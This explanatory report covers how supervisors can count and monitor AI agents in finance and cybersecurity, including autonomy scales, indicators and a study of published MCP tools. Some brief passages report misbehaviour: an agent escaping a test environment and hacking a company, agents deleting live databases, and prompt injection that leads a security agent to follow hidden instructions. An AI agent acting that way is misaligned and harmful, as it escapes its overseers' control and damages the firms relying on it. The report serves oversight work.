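# Monitoring the early deployment of AI agents in finance and cybersecurity

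## What is being monitored, and why start before agents are widespread

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with tools that let it take actions such as running code, moving money or changing network settings. Banks, payment companies and security teams have begun to use agents, mostly on limited tasks and with people checking the results. Monitoring early deployment means finding out where agents are used, what they do and how much freedom they have, while there are still few of them. It also means noticing when their use spreads to tasks where mistakes would do more harm.

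### The parts of an agent

A tool is a function that the model can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself, and each use is a tool call. An agent that pays a company's suppliers might call one tool to read an account balance, another to check an invoice against the order, and a third to send the payment. Stein (2026) calls these three kinds perception, reasoning and action tools in *How are AI agents used?*, a study of some 177,000 published tools. Only the payment tool is an action tool, because it changes an outside system. A security agent might use the same three kinds of tool to read the alerts about an office laptop, compare them with known attacks, and cut the laptop off from the network.

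Many tools are provided to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools through this standard. For example, the server for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase lets an agent send cryptocurrency. Most tools give an agent access to one narrow environment, but general-purpose tools give it access to an unrestricted one, such as a web browser or a whole computer. An agent with a browser and a password might therefore make a payment on a bank's website even without a payment tool.

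Autonomy is how far an agent proceeds without a person directing or approving its steps. As Stein points out, it depends on how the agent is configured, not on which tools it has. The same payment agent can stop for a signature before every transfer, only before transfers above a certain sum, or never. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a scale for finance that runs from T0, where the system only reads or suggests, to T4, where it acts within fixed limits and people are told afterwards. Their loan agent pauses before each write to a system (T2), while their trade-surveillance agent closes low-scoring alerts by itself and escalates the doubtful ones (T3). Their example of T4 is approving card payments within milliseconds. This example poses a problem for anyone counting agents, because banks already widely use ordinary machine-learning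 models for this work, and those models are highly autonomous but are not language models with tools.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage records by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, acknowledges this and defines agents by their ability to use tools. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper on scoring agents from their code, defines them as systems that can achieve complex goals autonomously. An AI payment system that waits for a signature before each transfer meets the first definition but arguably not the second. The tool-based definition works better for monitoring because tool calls leave records, and observers can measure autonomy separately instead of using it to decide which systems to count.

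### From a published tool to an incident

Deployment leaves traces at six stages, and each trace supports a different conclusion.

| Stage | What an observer can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes a tool | That agents could now take this action, and since when | Whether anyone uses the tool |
| Users install it | Where interest is growing | Whether an agent ever calls it |
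| A firm tries it in a pilot | Which tasks firms consider worth trying | Whether the trial will last |
| Staff use it in routine work | Volume, tasks, how often people step in | Whether the output changes anything outside |
| The agent acts on real systems | Payments sent, machines isolated | Often, that an agent and not a person acted |
| An incident occurs | That harm is possible, and by what path | How many uneventful uses lie behind it; incidents that nobody disclosed |

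A tool's publication gives the earliest notice. In Stein's example, a developer put an unofficial Google Calendar tool on GitHub, the code-sharing site, in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its own chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI followed in August. One case cannot establish a usual lead time, though. Downloads are closer to actual use, but they show how often a tool is installed, not how often it is used, and they miss tools that run on remote servers. Stein thinks downloads may mostly reflect what developers are piloting.

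An agent's move from routine work to acting on real systems is easy to miss. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes a large bank whose agent looks for new fraud patterns around the clock and drafts rules to catch them. The agent is in heavy routine use and has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, but the bank's analysts still approve every new rule before it takes effect. A model provider may also be unable to tell from its records whether an agent is acting on real systems. Anthropic, for example, can see its model order financial trades but cannot tell whether anyone executes them.

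Some deployments skip stages. Hsu and colleagues cite a report by the bank BNY that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on an in-house platform. Tools that a bank builds for itself don't have to appear on a public site, so little activity in a public registry is weak evidence that banks have no such agents. Incidents can also happen early. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

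By late 2026 many large companies had agents somewhere in the middle of this sequence, and few let them act alone. In a November study of large American companies, PYMNTS, a payments news and research outlet, found that 89% used agentic AI but only 20% would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently. Inc. Russia reports that of 501 executives polled by the consultancy Deloitte, about 15% reported coordinated use of several agents at scale, while 42% were testing a small number. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, cited in Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026*, 40% of respondents at firms with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller firms stayed at 22%. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that among firms with autonomous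 agents, the share that allowed some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. So large a fall in one month may be due as much to who answered as to any change of policy. In finance, The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes agents as increasingly embedded in fraud detection and payment workflows at major banks, whereas the Financial Stability Board found little evidence of generative AI trading fully on its own. Averaging these surveys would be misleading because they asked different questions of different people.

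### Why finance and cybersecurity are high-risk

In both fields, an agent can finish an action before anyone reviews it. The Financial Stability Board warns that the risks of agents "can materialise at great speed", and that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps, each of which could introduce an error. A payment agent that misreads one supplier's account number could repeat the mistake throughout a payment run.

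Speed matters more because people cannot always undo the result. A mistaken cryptocurrency transfer can do immediate and irreversible damage, and Stein also points to agents in live use that deleted working databases. An engineer can reconnect a machine that the security agent has isolated, but if that machine is the server that handles a bank's payments, reconnecting it does not restore the payments that customers missed in the meantime.

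Many agents also run on the same few language models, so a fault or bad update in one model reaches every agent built on it at about the same time. Each bank may have tested its own agent and judged the risk small, but no single bank can see the large risk to the financial system as a whole. The Financial Stability Board expects common models to produce correlated behaviour, such as herding, that could worsen market stress. Stein mentions "agent bank runs", in which many agents withdraw deposits at once. Stein calls such structural risks mostly theoretical and says they have not yet materialised, but they are still a good reason to record which model an agent runs on.

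Cybersecurity has a further difficulty, because the same skills serve attack and defence. An agent that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank repair it or help a thief exploit it, so growth in the agent's use is hard to interpret without knowing who is using it. Attackers can also target a defender's agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, a technique called prompt injection. An agent with the power to isolate machines may follow those instructions. Finance and cybersecurity already overlap. According to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike said in October that a person in China had probably used AI agents to hack South Korean banks.

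### Monitoring, testing and a firm's own supervision

Capability testing, which is often called monitoring, measures what a model can do under controlled conditions. It does not show whether anyone has connected the model to a bank account. Anthropic's comparison of its usage records with outside test results suggests that people give agents less latitude than the models could handle, so test scores alone would overstate what agents do in practice. They could also understate the risk, since a mediocre model with broad permissions may do more harm than a highly capable one with read-only access.

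A firm that supervises its own agent monitors one deployment, which it can inspect in detail. For this kind of supervision, the final version of the Financial Stability Board's guidance, which CNA reported on 15 October 2026, recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. For the same purpose, Hsu and colleagues propose a document for each agent that states its limits and the tests that would show a breach.

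Monitoring agents across an economy requires comparable records from many firms. By October 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American agencies were asking banks what limits they put on agents, how they audit them and how they would shut them down, according to Khaleej Times, which cited people with knowledge of the inquiries. The uses covered included cyber defence. The answers help regulators supervise each bank, but regulators can combine them into a view of the whole sector only if the banks describe their agents in the same terms. Hsu and colleagues argue that the vocabulary for this does not exist. They say many institutions struggle even to state consistently which agents they have in production.

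### Whether to start early

Supervisors can measure growth only by comparing against an earlier count. If a supervisor first counts payment agents in 2028 and finds 400, the number could have risen slowly or jumped in the last quarter, and the firms may no longer have the records to show which. Anthropic makes the related point that its own figures exist because it chose to build a way to collect them.

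Controls are also likely to be easier to apply before firms depend on agents. While an agent handles a few invoices, a firm can add a spending limit or switch the agent off, and staff who know the work can take over. Once the firm has rebuilt the process around the agent, switching it off stops the work. Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* reports on a Tata Consultancy Services survey of over 1,300 executives, which hints at how little firms have prepared for this. In the survey, 90% cared about being able to work with different AI providers, but only 7% of companies had a company-wide plan for keeping operations going through a change of provider. The advantage of early controls is plausible, but these figures do not measure it. Hsu and colleagues also argue that if a serious accident forces regulators to act before a shared framework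 exists, the response will probably be crude and will harm useful deployments as well. They have a stake in this claim because they are proposing such a framework, but their reasoning does not depend on regulators adopting theirs.

Small numbers make early growth hard to measure. If 3 banks in a random sample of 200 have a payment agent, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4.3%. If a second sample a year later finds 6, the range is about 1.1% to 6.4%, which still overlaps heavily with the first even though the count has doubled. For privacy, Anthropic's system also drops any group of tasks that too few customers perform, so it can miss new uses when they begin. A supervisor can avoid much of this problem by asking every bank it oversees, which removes sampling error. With only six cases, it can also look into each one. This gives the supervisor a list of cases and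 a rough starting level, but not yet a reliable growth rate.

The problem of unstable definitions is harder to dismiss. A count of "agents" will jump whenever the word's meaning shifts, and the agents themselves change. The Financial Stability Board says in its final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), that an agent's actions and capabilities can change as it gains new tools or prompts. The remedy is to record each agent's model and version, its tools and permissions, who approves what, and the date. Hsu and colleagues ask for most of these details to identify a deployment. An analyst who has them can count past deployments again under a new definition, which is impossible with only a yearly total.

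Early monitoring takes staff time away from other work and burdens the firms that must answer questions. A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025) summarises the Financial Stability Board's finding that many financial authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring the weaknesses that AI brings. Some people also fear that early monitoring will lead to early rules. Anthropic, which sells agents and so has an interest here, argues that requiring humans to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. But a regulator can collect information without prescribing anything, and Khaleej Times describes the American inquiries as doing this. Supervisors can start with public records of tools and downloads, which take less work than questioning firms, though some questions are unavoidable because banks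 also build agents in-house. They can limit the work by asking first about agents with action tools, including any that can use a browser or a whole computer.

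## Choosing what to count

The number of agents at work in a bank depends on what the observer counts. Suppose a bank has one agent that pays suppliers and another that looks for fraud. On Monday the payment agent pays 200 invoices in a single session, or continuous stretch of work, and calls each of its three tools once per invoice. An observer could report one firm, two deployed systems, one payment session, 600 tool calls or 200 payments. If the bank took the payment agent's tools from a public site, the observer could also count the three published tools and the number of times the bank installed them.

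All of these counts are correct, but they suit different purposes. A count of firms shows how far agents have spread and whom a supervisor should question, but it gives a bank with one small trial the same weight as a bank with hundreds of agents. A count of deployed systems is better for decisions about controls, because permissions and approval rules are set for each system. Hsu and colleagues point out that the same product carries a different risk in a test environment with read-only access than with live credentials. A count of tool calls measures activity. A count of transactions comes closest to measuring possible harm, provided the observer also records their value.

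The available data often limit the choice. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its own coding product, but not when customers connect their own software to its models, so in those cases it counts individual tool calls. Deployed systems are hard to count where staff build agents on a shared platform. BNY's platform supports more than 125 live AI uses, and the total changes as staff build more. Hsu and colleagues suggest giving such a platform its own record, which states the most autonomy it allows any agent, and linking each agent's record to the platform's.

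### Why the figures for finance differ

Published figures for agents in finance range from a few per cent to about half. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) gives the highest, with 52% of financial firms already experimenting with agentic AI. The number comes from the survey behind the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). It is a share of financial firms, so it measures how common agents are within finance, and it includes firms that are only experimenting.

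The survey's results also depend on which firms answered. Fintech News reports that its 628 respondents included AI vendors and regulators. FinTech Global's *FinTechs dominate customer-facing AI use cases* reports that 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions answered the questions on uses of AI. The two groups can differ widely. For AI in mobile money, the figures were 51% for fintechs and 26% for traditional institutions. Combining the two groups gives about 40%, but the same rates would give under 29% in a country where nine in ten firms are traditional institutions. A banking supervisor should therefore not assume that the 52% applies to the banks it oversees.

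Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, found that 44% of 69 deployed systems, some of them pilots, served finance and banking. The study covered agents from all industries, so the figure measures the share of deployed agents used in finance. Respondents could name several industries for one system, and the three largest categories alone add up to 134%. Finance's share may be higher because the researchers recruited partly through their professional networks and four of them work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They warn against treating their results as fixed estimates of prevalence.

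Stein's figures cover the supply of tools and interest in them. Business management, finance and customer service together have a much smaller share of downloads than of publications. Counted by tools, the category has 18% of publications and 4% of downloads. Counted by servers, it has 14% and 5%. The published shares differ because a server in this category offers about 13 tools on average, compared with 10 for an IT server. The category is much broader than finance and includes, for example, a server for working with Excel spreadsheets.

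Anthropic reports the lowest figure for finance, which made up no more than a few per cent of the tool calls it sampled from customers' software. Software engineering made up nearly half. Counting calls gives the most weight to agents that make many of them, such as coding agents that repeatedly edit the same files.

Such figures can all be true at once. Suppose an economy has ten financial firms and ten software firms, and five of the financial firms and all ten software firms run one agent each. Half of the financial firms then use agents, and a third of all agents are in finance. If each financial agent makes 100 tool calls a day and each software agent makes 1,000, finance accounts for 500 of 10,500 calls, or just under 5%.

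Shares can also hide growth. If the financial agents in this economy triple their calls while the software agents make five times as many as before, finance's share falls from 4.8% to 2.9%. An observer who tracked only the share would report a decline. It is safer to record the raw count and the denominator with every percentage.

Stein's categories give no matching figure for cybersecurity because they include security tools in the IT category, which makes up 67% of all published tools. Anyone monitoring security agents has to separate them from other IT agents before counting.

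### From use to risky use

A simple count of agents does not distinguish one that summarises invoices from one that pays them. The most useful detail to add is whether each agent only reads or also acts. Hsu and colleagues note that, judged by actions alone, a fully autonomous read-only agent is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. A read-only agent can still be risky if it has access to sensitive data.

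What an agent can do also depends on its environment. If it has a browser, for example, its reach depends on which accounts it can use, so a record of its tools needs to include those accounts. The figures also change depending on whether we count published tools or downloads. In Stein's data, action tools make up 36% of published tools but 65% of downloads, and general-purpose tools make up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads.

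An action's stakes are how much harm follows if it goes wrong. To score a very large number of tools, Stein matches each one to an occupation in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. Workers surveyed for O\*NET rate how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money and reputation, and Stein treats occupations that score above 75 out of 100 as high-stakes. This method takes little work, but it scores the occupation rather than the action, so a tool that processes medical images can get the same score as one that authorises prescriptions. In cybersecurity, the score can be too low. Computer systems administration ranks as medium-stakes, although an administrator's tool might be able to shut down a bank's payment server. A supervisor assessing a few dozen agents can do better by recording the largest sum each can pay or the most important machine each can disconnect.

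To judge reversibility, Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes. Drafting a memo is fully reversible, blocking a card is partly reversible, and moving funds is irreversible. They designed the classes for finance, and the classes fit security work less well because the harm from isolating a machine depends on which machine it is. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action, while Hsu and colleagues class such messages as hard to reverse. Two observers using these different definitions could therefore count different numbers of irreversible actions in the same logs.

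The last attribute is scale, which covers the number and value of an agent's actions and the number of people they affect. A count of systems does not show differences in scale. Of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed, 43% served hundreds of users, while 26% served between tens of thousands and more than a million a day.

Observers need to record these attributes together for each agent or action, because separate totals do not show how often they occur together. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible and that 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The share that was irreversible and involved no person could be anywhere from zero to 0.8%, or up to about 8,000 calls in its sample of nearly a million.

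A single risk score also loses information. On Anthropic's ten-point scales, a group of tool calls for autonomous cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. The low risk score may be reasonable if the sums were small or the trades were simulated, but the score does not show this. An entry such as "sends cryptocurrency, irreversible, no approval, limit $100" would show the reason.

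### Measuring autonomy

One simple measure of autonomy is the number of steps an agent takes before a person intervenes. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps. But ten balance checks matter less than one payment, so researchers have proposed measures that consider more than the number of steps.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines five levels by the user's role. With the payment agent, a clerk acting as an *operator* runs the process and asks the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the invoices with the agent and can take over its work. A *consultant* gives guidance while the agent plans and carries out the job. An *approver* steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs a signature for an important action. An *observer* can only watch the agent and switch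 it off.

The essay proposes assigning levels through an "assisted evaluation". The tester first gives the agent a set of tasks with no human help. If the agent reaches the required success rate, it gets the highest level. Otherwise the tester repeats the tasks with increasing human involvement until the agent succeeds, and the kind of help it needed determines its level. This requires a working copy of the agent, realistic tasks, a person on standby and a log of everything that person does.

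The method has a serious weakness for monitoring because it measures how much help an agent needs to do well, which may differ from how much supervision it gets. For example, a firm might let an unreliable payment agent run unsupervised. The agent would fail the unassisted round and receive a lower autonomy level, even though a supervisor would want to know about this deployment more than most.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes assessing an agent's autonomy by reading its code. For agents built with AutoGen, an open-source framework, an inspector can look up whether the agent asks for human input at every step, only before it finishes, or never. Other settings show whether it can run arbitrary code, whether it works in a sealed-off environment, how long it may continue, and whether it keeps logs. The inspector needs the source code and the settings in use but does not have to run the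 agent, so the method is practical for many agents. However, a public copy of the code may show only the default settings, not the ones a bank has chosen.

In the paper's test of the method, three researchers scored ten applications. Their agreement was 0.65 on the role of humans, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was only 0.30 on what actions the agents could take, partly because developers can add their own tools. Settings can also mislead. An AutoGen agent that asks for input at every step may continue after a delay if its developer has set an automatic reply. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also objects that code does not show how people and agents interact in practice.

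That information has to come from approval logs. Hsu and colleagues would check how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject what the agent proposes. A supervisor could request the settings of every agent, since firms already hold them, and approval logs only for agents with action tools. Assisted evaluation costs more and suits a few important agents. It can show whether they are reliable enough for the freedom they have.

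### Indicators for both fields

The indicators below combine units with attributes of risk. A direct indicator measures agent use itself, while a proxy indicator measures something that tends to rise and fall with it. The delays are rough estimates. In Stein's comparison of sources, public tools come earliest and surveys come months to a year later. The other delays depend on how quickly firms and providers share their records.

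| Indicator | Unit | Denominator | Likely source | Delay | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Finance** | | | | | |
| Firms with an agent in routine use | Firm | All supervised firms | Supervisor's questionnaire | Months to a year | Direct |
| Agents that can pay without approval | Deployed system | All agents that can pay | Firms' lists of agents and settings | Months | Direct |
| New payment tools | Published tool | All new tools | Public code sites and registries | Days to weeks | Proxy |
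| Downloads of payment servers | Installation | All server downloads | Public package sites | About a month | Proxy |
| Irreversible financial calls with no person involved | Tool call | All financial tool calls | Model providers | Weeks to months | Direct |
| Value of payments sent by agents | Transaction | Value of all payments | Banks and payment companies | Days to weeks, if agent payments carry a label | Direct |
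| **Cybersecurity** | | | | | |
| Firms whose security agents can change systems | Firm | All firms surveyed | Survey | Months to a year | Direct |
| Agents that can isolate machines without approval | Deployed system | All security agents | Firms' lists of agents and settings | Months | Direct |
| New password-guessing tools | Published tool | All new security tools | Public code sites and registries | Days to weeks | Proxy |
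| Security actions with no person involved, excluding tests | Tool call | All security tool calls | Model providers | Weeks to months | Direct |
| Alerts an agent closed without review | Alert | All alerts closed | Security software logs | Days | Direct |
| Attacks in which investigators found an agent | Incident | All attacks investigated | Incident reports | Months or longer | Direct |

Pairing a fast proxy with a slower direct indicator gives early notice of a change and a way to check it later. If developers publish many new payment tools but the value of agent payments stays flat, the tools have probably attracted interest but little use. Direct indicators can also miss a lot. For example, the number of attacks in which investigators found an agent depends on how many attacks they examined and what evidence the attackers left behind.

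### A worked example: agents that can pay without approval

Stein's count of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, but it doesn't show whether agents are starting to spend money by themselves, which a supervisor might worry about. Stein also grades each server's "payment autonomy" from 0, for no payment function, to 4, for sending payments directly. This scale measures what the tools can do, rather than how independently agents use them. An agent that uses a grade 4 server may still ask a person before every payment. An agent could also pay using a server that controls a whole computer, which Stein gives as an example of grade 0.

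The supervisor therefore needs a definition that covers the agent and its settings. One possibility is *a deployed agent in live use on the day of the count whose tools, logins and settings let it send money to an outside party before a person has seen and accepted the payee and amount*. Under this definition, the supervisor counts deployed systems, including those that could make such a payment but have not yet done so. The supervisor should therefore also ask how many such payments each agent made in the past three months.

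| Case | Count it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays sums up to £500 alone and asks about larger ones | Yes | Small payments go out unseen; record the limit and the daily total |
| It asks, then pays if nobody answers within an hour | Yes | Nobody has accepted the payment |
| A manager approves 200 payments at once | Only if the manager cannot see each payee and amount | A total does not show where the money goes |
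| A customer tells it to buy when a price falls below a set level | Yes | The customer approved a rule, not the particular payment |
| It creates a link through which a customer pays | No | The customer makes the payment |
| It has no payment tool but has a browser logged in to a bank account | Yes, if the bank asks for no further approval | The login lets it pay |
| Three agents find, prepare and submit a payment together | Yes, as one system | Together they can pay, even if none could do so alone |
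| It moves money between the firm's own accounts | No | No outside party receives money; record it separately |
| An ordinary machine-learning model approves card payments | No | It is not a language model with tools |

The hardest case is an agent whose approver accepts every proposal within seconds. Hsu and colleagues would place this agent in a higher autonomy tier, whatever approval its settings require. But the approver might rarely reject proposals because the agent rarely makes mistakes, and any cut-off in seconds would be arbitrary. Hsu and colleagues suggest a test in which the firm occasionally inserts a wrong but harmless proposal, intercepts it before it takes effect, and records whether the approver catches it. Until firms run such tests, the supervisor can report these agents on a separate line.

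Suppose the supervisor oversees 60 banks with 900 agents, 40 of which can send payments. Twelve of these, spread over four banks, meet the definition, and another five are doubtful because their approver has never rejected anything. The main result is 12 of 40 payment agents, or 30%, and including the doubtful cases raises it to 17, or 43%. The same 12 agents are 1.3% of all agents and are present in 7% of banks, so a headline with only one of these percentages could make the problem look large or negligible.

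## Tracking the tools published for agents

A supervisor needs answers from every bank to count the agents that can pay without approval. It can learn something about what agents are able to do before asking anyone, because developers publish many of the agents' tools on open websites. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, built a monitor of these sites in collaboration with the Bank of England, and Stein's study of 177,000 tools explains how it works. The monitor provides good evidence of what agents could do with public tools and when this became possible, but much weaker evidence of what agents actually do.

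### From a search to a list of tools

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mention "mcp server" in their name, tags, description or README, the file that introduces a project. Each project also needed at least one star, GitHub's version of a bookmark. Another 2,437 servers in the final data came from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Stein also checked two well-known lists of servers, but all 1,366 servers taken from them were already on GitHub or Smithery.

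The search produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 reject documentation, lists of links and unrelated code. Stein also excluded servers with no clearly defined tools. This left 19,388 servers, about a quarter of the candidates, with 177,436 tools in total.

The same model then labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action and assigned it a narrower function, based on its name, description and inputs. "execute_trade", for example, is an action tool grouped with calendar and social media tools, while wallet operations are grouped with logins. These narrower functions do not separate out financial tools, so Stein ran another classification for payments. The model classified tools as general-purpose or not server by server, since the tools on a server usually work in the same environment.

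Matching tools to kinds of work was harder, because O\*NET contains 18,796 task descriptions, too many for the model to process at once. Stein sorted them into 400 clusters under 12 broad categories. The model picks a category, then one of about 33 clusters within it, then one of about 47 tasks, so it considers about 92 options in total. For a tool that analyses a share portfolio, it might pick the category of business management, finance and customer service, then the investment portfolio management cluster, then the task of evaluating investment performance. The task is linked to an occupation, whose score in the O\*NET survey is used to measure the stakes.

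Stein measured usage by monthly download counts from npm and PyPI, the main public sites for JavaScript and Python packages. Only 3,854 servers, a fifth of the total, had a match there, so the download figures cover only those servers.

Stein read the README of each older server on 1 October 2025 and of each server created since then on 1 February 2026. The totals count all of a server's tools from the date the server was created, which makes the early counts too high. For example, a server that began in January 2025 as a balance checker and gained a payment tool in August would be counted as having the payment tool since January. The totals also omit servers that their developers deleted before October 2025, which lowers the early counts.

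Some evidence suggests that descriptions change slowly. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 servers for 89 days and found that only 8.6% had their descriptions rewritten. But a few very active servers accounted for most of the changes, and those may be the ones that matter. A supervisor who repeats the search every month and keeps a copy of each README would avoid both errors from then on.

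### How reliable the labels are

Fourteen people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning checked the model's labels. Six labelled 100 servers each and eight labelled 100 tools each, without seeing the model's answers. In the table, kappa measures how closely the people agreed with each other, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

| Label | Applied to | Agreement with the model | Kappa |
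|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | Tools | 81% | 0.7 |
| Narrower function, where the label above matched | Tools | 85% | 0.5 |
| Broad category of work | Tools | 74% | 0.57 |
| Broad category of work | Servers | 78% | 0.32 |
| General-purpose or narrow | Servers | 72% | 0.3 |
| Type of payment function | Servers | 83% | 0.42 |

Agreement percentages can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. More than two thirds of servers belong to IT, so two people who assigned categories at random in the same proportions as Stein's data would agree on about half of the servers. This is why 78% agreement with the model can correspond to a kappa of only 0.32.

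The distinction between action and perception is the most reliable of these labels. The least reliable is whether a server is general-purpose, because the labellers often disagreed about it. Stein's instructions to the model also include an example in which a server with almost no documentation counts as general-purpose. This probably has little effect, since only servers with clearly defined tools were included in the data, but labelling such servers "unclear" would be safer.

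The MCP standard lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, and a monitor could also check the model's labels against these marks. However, in a random sample of servers that Afsar managed to start, 58.8% of tools had no such marks.

### The shift towards action tools

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024, when MCP was new, to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Stein attributes most of the change to tools for controlling browsers and computers, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the same period, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads involved action tools. A bank's payment agent could therefore work through a browser, where it is harder to restrict than with a tool built only for payments.

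The direction of the shift is plausible, but its size depends on how Stein counts uses. Users install whole servers, and Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose users install a browser server and a search server 100 times each. If the browser server has 20 action tools and 5 perception tools, and the search server has one perception tool, action tools get 2,000 of 2,600 uses, or 77%, even though half of the installations were of the search server. A popular server with many action tools can therefore raise the action share a lot, even if agents rarely call most of those tools.

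Downloads are also highly concentrated, with 13 servers accounting for 79% of them on npm and 13 for 43% on PyPI. Mislabeling one of these servers could noticeably change the result. The figures for registered companies are not an independent check, because their servers received 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Two simple checks would be to count each installation once according to the server's main function and to repeat the calculation without the 13 largest servers.

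Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. The early shares reflect a small group of developers trying out a new standard, so part of the shift may come from different people joining rather than the same people giving their agents more power.

Even an accurate count of installations is a poor measure of use. A developer who sets up a new virtual machine every day may download the same server every day, while a company that keeps its own copy may download it once and use it for months. Someone who switches on a ready-made connector in a chatbot downloads nothing. IT tools made up 67% of published tools, and servers for IT work received 90% of downloads. The download figure probably overstates software work's share of use, because developers are the people most likely to install packages themselves.

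Smithery's own usage counts, which include servers that run remotely, provide a partial check on the download figures. Stein reports that IT tools made up about 80% of uses on Smithery between January and August 2025. Servers for business management, finance and customer service had 7% of uses, compared with 5% of package downloads. When tools are counted instead of servers, the same category had 15% of uses and 4% of downloads, although this comparison again assumes that every use of a server involves all its tools. The download figures may therefore understate finance's prominence.

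Package downloads also cover a shrinking share of the market. The official MCP registry was small when Stein collected the data, but Afsar found that it grew from 16,548 servers to 24,135 between 14 July and 22 August 2026. Over those weeks, servers that run only remotely rose from 43% to 50% of the registry and overtook those that users can only install locally. A monitor built today should include this registry and get usage data on remote servers from another source, such as the companies that host them.

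Adding the registry takes more work than copying its entries. Its records contain no descriptions of individual tools, according to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a count of 21,643 servers in the same registry. The observer therefore has to find each server's README or connect to the server and request its list of tools, but connecting often fails. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports that only 76 of 179 remote addresses from the official registry and Smithery accepted a connection.

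Location data have similar limits. About half of the downloads of servers with action tools came from the United States, but this figure counts only downloads from PyPI and covers 528 servers. Still, downloads of one server for making trades came mainly from Cyprus, which the Cypriot regulator might want to ask about. The data do not identify the users, and a download by a rented computer shows that computer's location, which may not be the trader's.

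### Payment servers

The table below explains Stein's payment grades, with examples from the instructions given to the model.

| Grade | What the server can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing specific to payments | A server for controlling a whole computer |
| 1 | Read information about payments | A server that shows bank balances and past transactions |
| 2 | Create a payment link or request | An agent prepares a link and someone else pays |
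| 3 | Pay through another company | A server that uses Stripe or PayPal |
| 4 | Pay directly | A server that sends cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key it holds |

Grades 3 and 4 differ in the route the money takes, not in whether a person approves the payment. The route matters because a payment company can block a suspicious transfer or help to trace it. Cryptocurrency payments may involve no such company and are harder to reverse. Stein found a trend towards tools that let agents pay directly in cryptocurrency.

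Stein's count of payment servers, which rose from 47 to 1,578 in 13 months, may include some that cannot send money. The study's text describes them all as able to execute payments, but the chart caption refers to servers with any payment tools, which could include grades 1 and 2. A supervisor who wants to track agents sending money should count only grades 3 and 4 and report them separately.

The count also leaves out some servers that an agent could use to pay. Under the instructions, servers for general computer control get grade 0, as do servers whose documentation is too poor to show a payment function.

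The 83% agreement on payments is less reassuring than it looks, because payment servers make up only about 8% of the data. If the labellers' 100 servers were a random sample, a model that labelled every server "no payments" would have been right about 92% of the time. A better test would have people label several hundred servers that the model graded 3 or 4 and several hundred that it graded 0. This would show how many payment servers the model misses and how many other servers it wrongly counts, which an analyst needs to know to correct the total.

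### Why supply can grow without demand

Publishing a server has become much easier because coding agents can write most of it, so growth in the number of payment servers doesn't necessarily mean that more people want agents to make payments. Stein searched each project's first month for traces of coding agents, such as a credit to Claude Code, an agent's settings file or a change made by a known bot account. The share of new servers with these traces rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

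The true share may be higher. Stein also ran a commercial AI-text detector on the READMEs of 197 projects, and only 28% of the projects whose README it attributed to AI had traces of a coding agent in their history. But the two methods measure different things, because a developer can write the code alone and use a chatbot for the README. Some of the rise could also come from coding agents leaving clearer traces than they used to.

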